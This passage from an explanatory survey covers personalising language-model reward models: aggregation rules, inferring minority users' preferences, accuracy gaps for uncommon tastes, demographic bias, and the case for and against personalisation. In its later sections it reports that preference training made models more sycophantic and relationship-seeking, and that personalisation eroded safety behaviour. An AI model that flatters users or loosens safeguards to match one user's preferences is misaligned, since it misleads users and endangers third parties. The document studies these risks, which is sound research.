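where Z₁ and Z₂ are the current averages of e^r₁ and e^r₂. As an output becomes rare, the average for the reward function that favours it falls, so its multiplier rises and it recovers. Averaging the two reward functions first would remove this protection.

They prove that the loop settles near a mixture with shares q and 1 − q if the two functions' favourite outputs do not overlap, everything else becomes less likely in every round, and each function scores the other's favourites well below its own. For a group with a 20% share, its reward function must score the majority's favourites at least 1.6 below its own, since e^−1.6 is 0.2. A group with a 5% share needs a gap of 3. With smaller gaps, the proof does not rule out that the group disappears, so the guarantee is weakest for small groups with mild preferences.

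Falahati and colleagues interpret the result as a weighted Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the weighted product of what each side gains. This interpretation holds when each group values only its own favourites, in which case the best shares are exactly q and 1 − q. It does not fit the three-answer example, because both groups see some value in the summary. If the loop used the majority's rewards 80% of the time and the minority's 20%, it would settle at 80% detailed answers and 20% short ones. Near that point, each round would cut the summary's probability to about 6% of its previous value, and this compromise would soon vanish from the training data.

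## Fitting the system to each user, and who is served worse

If the policy adapts to each person, a developer no longer has to settle every conflict between groups with an aggregation rule. Someone who likes brevity can get short answers without everyone else getting them too. But the system must first learn what each person likes, which takes longer when that person's preferences are uncommon. It also should not follow some preferences, even if it has learned them correctly.

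### What happens with a new user

Poddar and colleagues describe the usual procedure for VPL, their method that infers a user vector from past choices. In general form it has four steps:

1. Start from the population prior, a description of users in general. With two groups, this is each group's share of the training data.
2. Ask the user to compare a few pairs of responses, or observe choices that the user makes anyway.
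3. Update the prior. With two groups, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of membership by how much likelier each answer is from one group than from the other.
4. Act on the updated estimate, and repeat as more answers arrive.

VPL's policy takes the user vector as an input and trains in advance on vectors drawn from the prior, so it needs no further training for a new user. P3L, the method of Kalra and colleagues, accepts any number of answers but then trains a policy for the new user's reward.

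Poddar and colleagues also choose which comparisons to show each user, looking for the set whose answers should reveal the most about the user vector. In simulated control tasks, policies reached the same performance with half as many comparisons as when they were chosen at random. They suggest the technique could carry over to language models but did not test this.

### What rarity costs

Suppose members of a minority give a certain answer 75% of the time and everyone else gives it 25% of the time. Each such answer triples the odds that the user belongs to the minority, and each opposite answer divides them by three. The table shows the probability that the user belongs to the minority after a run of answers typical of it.

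| Group's share | No answers | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 43% | 69% | 87% | 95% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 32% | 59% | 81% |
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 16% | 36% | 62% |

If the system adopts the minority's preferences once membership is more likely than not, it needs two typical answers from a user for a 20% group and four for a 2% group. Real members also give some untypical answers, so a member takes four questions on average to first give two more typical answers than untypical ones, and eight to reach a lead of four. If only a third of the questions divide the groups, as with random pairs in the running example, the averages are 12 and 24.

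Until the system identifies a user as a member of a smaller group, it gives them the majority's answers, even if its reward model represents their group perfectly. Identification takes only about two more typical answers for every tenfold drop in the group's share of users, but someone who asks three questions and leaves may never get answers that suit their group.

A lower threshold would shorten the delay, but the system would mistake more non-members for members. Among 1,000 users, 20 of whom belong to a 2% group, about 11 members and 61 non-members would give the group's typical answer twice in a row. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much each side loses when the system misjudges them. In the earlier Pell Grant example, the majority preferred to leave the grant out by a reward gap of 1, and low-income students preferred to hear about it by a gap of 5. Mentioning the grant then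 has the higher expected reward whenever the probability of low income exceeds one in six, so with a 20% group the system should mention it to everybody from the start. This reasoning assumes that the two groups' reward gaps can be compared.

Choosing informative questions can make matters worse for rare groups. Under the prior, a question that separates a 20% group from the rest has about eight times the expected information of one that separates a 2% group equally well, so a method that maximises expected information will ask about the 20% group first. A builder can reserve one early question for a rare preference with high stakes, or offer a setting such as "keep answers short" so that the user can state the preference and the system doesn't have to infer it.

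### How much people gain

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested personalisation on the people it was meant for. They brought back 530 participants from 52 countries, two years after these people had rated answers for the PRISM dataset. Each participant talked to four models side by side, without knowing which was which:

- Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, as its developer released it
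- the same model after further training on all PRISM participants' preferences pooled together
- the same model after further training that also learned a vector for each participant
- a model whose instructions included a description of the participant.

Participants clearly preferred the two models with further training to the other two, but the personal vectors added only a marginal gain over pooled training. The descriptions had little effect, whether they contained only demographic details or also a summary of the participant's past preferences, and whether the model had 8 or 70 billion parameters.

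Several things may explain the small gain. PRISM has only about 46 ratings per participant, and tastes may change in two years. The original answers were also supposed to stay under 50 words, so people had little chance to show what length they prefer. Kirk and colleagues add that pooled training can personalise a little, because people with different tastes ask different questions. A small average gain could still include a large one for a few people with unusual tastes.

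The personal vectors came from a method that Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, which also trains a generic vector for users it has never seen. The method does much better on simulated users. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight approaches on three datasets and found that the gain from personalisation depended on how much users disagreed. Where simulated users had directly opposed tastes, the best and worst methods differed by up to 36%. On Reddit summaries labelled by the five busiest human annotators, nearly all the methods did equally well. Each of these annotators agreed with the majority vote on 81% to 87% of pairs. Dong and colleagues estimate that people repeat their own judgements at most 90% of the time, which leaves roughly 3 to 9 points for personalisation to gain.

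They also used Personal-LLM's simulated users to measure how well the methods adapt to new users. After seeing only 30 to 300 comparisons, GPO, which learns from examples of past choices, was nearly as accurate as a separate reward model trained on a user's complete data. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using a single model for everyone. Thirty comparisons is still a lot to need from one user, since the Chatbot Arena data that Ryan and colleagues used for their benchmark contain 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users, or about 2.5 each.

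### Who gains less

Average gains from personalisation can hide users it doesn't help. Dong and colleagues call someone a minority user if the majority vote matches that person's choices less than half the time. One of the eight simulated users in Personal-LLM was a minority user, matching the majority 33% of the time. A single reward model failed to predict this user's choices, a separate model for each user succeeded, and one shared model with personal vectors partly succeeded.

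In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) studied the problem with larger groups. On Personal-LLM, they defined the minority as the 15% of users whose preferences had the least support among the other users. On the DSP dataset, they assigned each of three uncommon preferences to 5% of users, and two common ones to 25% and 60%. The table shows the percentage of choices that each reward model predicted correctly.

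| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| VPL | 50.3 | 86.7 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
| GPO | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| Vector for each user (Li and colleagues' method) | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| The same, with extra weight on minority data | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

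On Personal-LLM, VPL and GPO predicted the minority's preferences less accurately than a single model did. GPO's 34% is surprising because its average was good in Dong and colleagues' test on the same benchmark, though the two set-ups differ. On DSP, VPL's results were almost the same as the single model's, which is what posterior collapse would produce. These two methods may therefore have failed for reasons other than rarity.

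The fourth row is better evidence on rarity. Learning a vector for each user raised minority accuracy by 14 points on one dataset and 38 on the other, and hardly changed majority accuracy. Effective personalisation can therefore help minority users most and still predict their choices less accurately than the majority's, here by 19 and 9 points. Minority users' choices are not inherently harder to predict, because when Zhao and colleagues continued training a model on minority data alone, it predicted 87% and 83% of them. Its accuracy on the majority fell to 74% and 49%.

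PAFO tries to combine such specialists. It trains one reward model on everybody's data and additional copies on each minority's data. A final model then learns to reproduce the preference probability that the specialist for the user's group gives for each comparison. Group labels are needed only during training, but the final model still identifies users partly by a vector learned for their ID, which new users don't have. Putting extra weight on minority data is simpler, but on DSP it lowered the majority's result by 2 points while raising the minority's by 3.

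*P-GenRM* (2026) appears to point the other way. It reports the accuracy of a personalised reward model on PRISM for persona groups with between 18 and 930 comparisons each. Accuracy averaged 65.2% across groups, with a standard deviation of only 4 points. At the median size of 105 comparisons, the standard error is nearly 5 points, so the spread is no larger than chance would produce. But the gap in the PAFO experiments is between common and uncommon preferences, and a small persona group can have the same preferences as everybody else.

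The PAFO results are a limited guide to real people because they come from benchmark users, and the researchers chose what share of those users were in the minority. In a parallel experiment in *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o imitated each participant. It recovered the overall ranking of the four models but matched individual judgements far less well than people match their own. The imitated participants were also much more alike than the real ones.

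### Demographic bias in reward models

A reward model can also treat people differently based on who they appear to be, even when no personalisation is intended. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a current open model, on pairs of prompts that differed only in a demographic detail. The model gave the same response systematically higher rewards when the prompt described a white or male person.

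This difference alone would not change a policy, because adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the differences between the scores unchanged. The paper's more important finding is that the reward model favours content tailored to the version of the prompt it is scoring, so training encourages the policy to write different answers for different demographic groups, even when the right answer is the same.

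*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes an easily copied test that adds a phrase such as "I am a woman" or "I am a man" to the start of a response and checks whether the reward changes. People rarely write this way, but the change would not cancel when two responses are compared, since the phrase can be in only one of them. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) investigates bias against African American Language, and Elle found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes.

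One likely cause is that few people supply the data. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, cite one project in which five contractors produced half of the data, and another in which about 20 workers produced 80%. They call the result implicit personalisation, because the system adapts to a few annotators whom its users never chose. *Rejected Dialects* adds that most reward-model datasets include little information about their annotators.

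Language models that predict people's choices directly also do better for some groups than others. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) had six models predict which proposals people would choose from the programmes of the Brazilian politicians Lula and Bolsonaro. All six were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives or centrists, but three predicted women's choices better and two predicted men's better. A builder therefore has to test the model in use, because another model may be more accurate for a different group.

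### Demographic labels or a few answers

Age and country are usually weak evidence for personalising a system, though developers often know them before they know any of a user's preferences. In the earlier example, 25% of younger users and 15% of older ones preferred brief answers. The odds that a younger user prefers brevity are therefore only 1.9 times the odds for an older user, while one typical answer in the calculation above multiplies the odds by 3.

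Experiments have also found that demographic details add little to predictions of individuals' answers. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained language models to predict how individuals would rate texts. Adding gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve the predictions, but training on a person's own ratings improved them by a relatively large margin. The paper acknowledges that other demographic attributes might have helped more. *ExpertIVS* (2026) simulates how individuals in 12 countries answer questions about values, using written accounts of each person's values. Removing demographic details reduced accuracy only from 90.78% to 90.54%, though the details did help as a starting guess for questions that no such account covered.

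Demographic labels therefore belong in the prior, if anywhere, and should lose influence as the user gives more answers. Even in the prior, a label gives the system a worse starting guess about someone who differs from most of their demographic group than it would have without the label. This adds to the delay for people whose unusual preferences already take longer to learn.

### Arguments for and against

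The main argument for personalisation is that people legitimately disagree, and a single policy has to disappoint some of them. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues list ease of use, better-fitting answers and more user control among the benefits, and argue that personalisation could bring under-represented groups into the development of language models. They also question whether a shared policy is neutral, citing a finding by Perez and colleagues that more RLHF training gave models more polarised views on subjects such as gun rights and immigration.

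The best-supported objection to personalisation is that it can make models flatter users. In *PRISM-X*, preference training made models more sycophantic, more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and wordier. Participants rewarded these traits in conversations that lasted minutes, but the long-term effects are unknown. Pooled training had this effect too, so the cause is training on immediate choices, which personalisation also does. A reward model that predicts every user's choices perfectly can still train a system to flatter, so none of the tests for collapse would detect the problem.

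Another worry is that users will separate into camps, each hearing its own opinions repeated. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues argue this by analogy with social media feeds and online news. The risk is greatest when a system infers a user's politics and then adjusts what it says about the world. Adjusting only the length or tone of its answers gives users little reason to diverge.

Inferring preferences can also reveal sensitive traits. A user vector built from conversations about medicine or religion may encode facts that the user never chose to disclose, and deleting demographic labels from the data doesn't remove them. When *ExpertIVS* tried to reconstruct demographic details from accounts of people's values, accuracy ranged from 39.5% in Kenya to 59.2% in the United Kingdom, which the paper describes as limited information. But these figures are averages over several details, and one sensitive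 trait may be easier to guess than the rest. Participants in *PRISM-X* preferred being asked for their preferences over having them inferred from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles.

Finally, a user's choices give no information about other people's interests. Someone who wants a convincing threatening letter will consistently prefer the more frightening draft, and a reward model fitted to that person will predict those choices accurately. Personalisation may also weaken safeguards by accident. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that performed well on safety and reasoning tests and fine-tuned it on individual users' preferences. Its scores on those tests fell by up to 20% with the two simulated datasets but stayed stable with the Reddit summaries, where users mostly agreed. The danger may therefore be smaller with real users, but a developer can easily check for such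 losses by running the same safety tests before and after personalisation.

### Which preferences a system should follow

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues propose limits in three tiers. Laws and international rules set restrictions that neither the provider nor users can change. The provider may add its own restrictions or requirements, and users can tailor the system within those limits. The framework specifies who sets each limit but not where it should lie, and a provider could still set its own tier to suit its business.

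The same paper distinguishes three things a system might adapt to: a user's communication style, a user's values, and facts about the user. Adapting to style is the least disputed, because whether an answer is long or short, formal or casual, technical or simple mostly concerns the person who reads it. Remembering facts about the user raises privacy questions, but it can make an answer more correct, as when a recipe leaves out an ingredient the user is allergic to.

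Facts should not change from user to user. A system may explain a vaccine's side effects in simpler words to one reader than to another, but it should give both the same rates. Safety limits have to come from somewhere other than the learned preferences, because the people at risk are often not the ones whose preferences the system has learned. Researchers disagree most about contested moral and political questions, which lie between taste and fact. A system can describe the main positions to everybody, or argue from the user's own values when asked.

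These categories overlap. A system that shortens answers for a user who likes them short may cut a warning along with the padding, and the Pell Grant example began as a mild preference about what to leave out. Developers should therefore decide which content must always appear before they let the system adapt its style.

A developer can build such a limit with a weighted sum of shared reward functions, keeping the weight on truth the same for everybody and letting only the weights on style vary. In the running example, truth is worth 3 and the preferred length is worth 2. If a user's fitted weight on length grew to 4, a false answer of the preferred length would score 4 and beat a true answer of the other length, which would score 3. The developer can prevent this by keeping the difference that style can make below 3. This protection depends on how well the model recognises false answers,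 which user preferences do not improve.

### One policy, a policy per group or a policy per person

| Choice | When it fits | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for everybody | People mostly agree, many people must share one output, or the question concerns facts or safety | Accuracy for each group, and the rule that settles conflicts |
| A policy for each group | There are a few clear groups, each with enough data, and users can say which they belong to | Whether the groups are stable, and what happens to people who fit none of them |
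| A policy for each person | Tastes vary along many lines, users return often, and the choice affects mainly the user | Gains over pooled training on real users, accuracy for uncommon preferences, and safety before and after |

Given the *PRISM-X* result, one policy trained on a diverse population is the sensible starting point. Before personalising it, a builder can compare its accuracy with how often people make the same choice when asked again. If the two are close, personalisation can improve accuracy only slightly on average, though accuracy may still be far below average for a small group.

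A separate policy for each group works best when users explicitly choose their group. Choosing between "brief" and "detailed" takes one click, whether the user belongs to a 2% group or an 80% group, and is easy to reverse. If the system has to infer membership, it should let users correct the result.

A system can use a policy for each person alongside the other two. It can keep facts and safety rules the same for everyone, start each new user on the shared policy, and adapt its style as the user answers questions. It should ask a question when a wrong guess would harm a rare group much more than the question would inconvenience everyone else.
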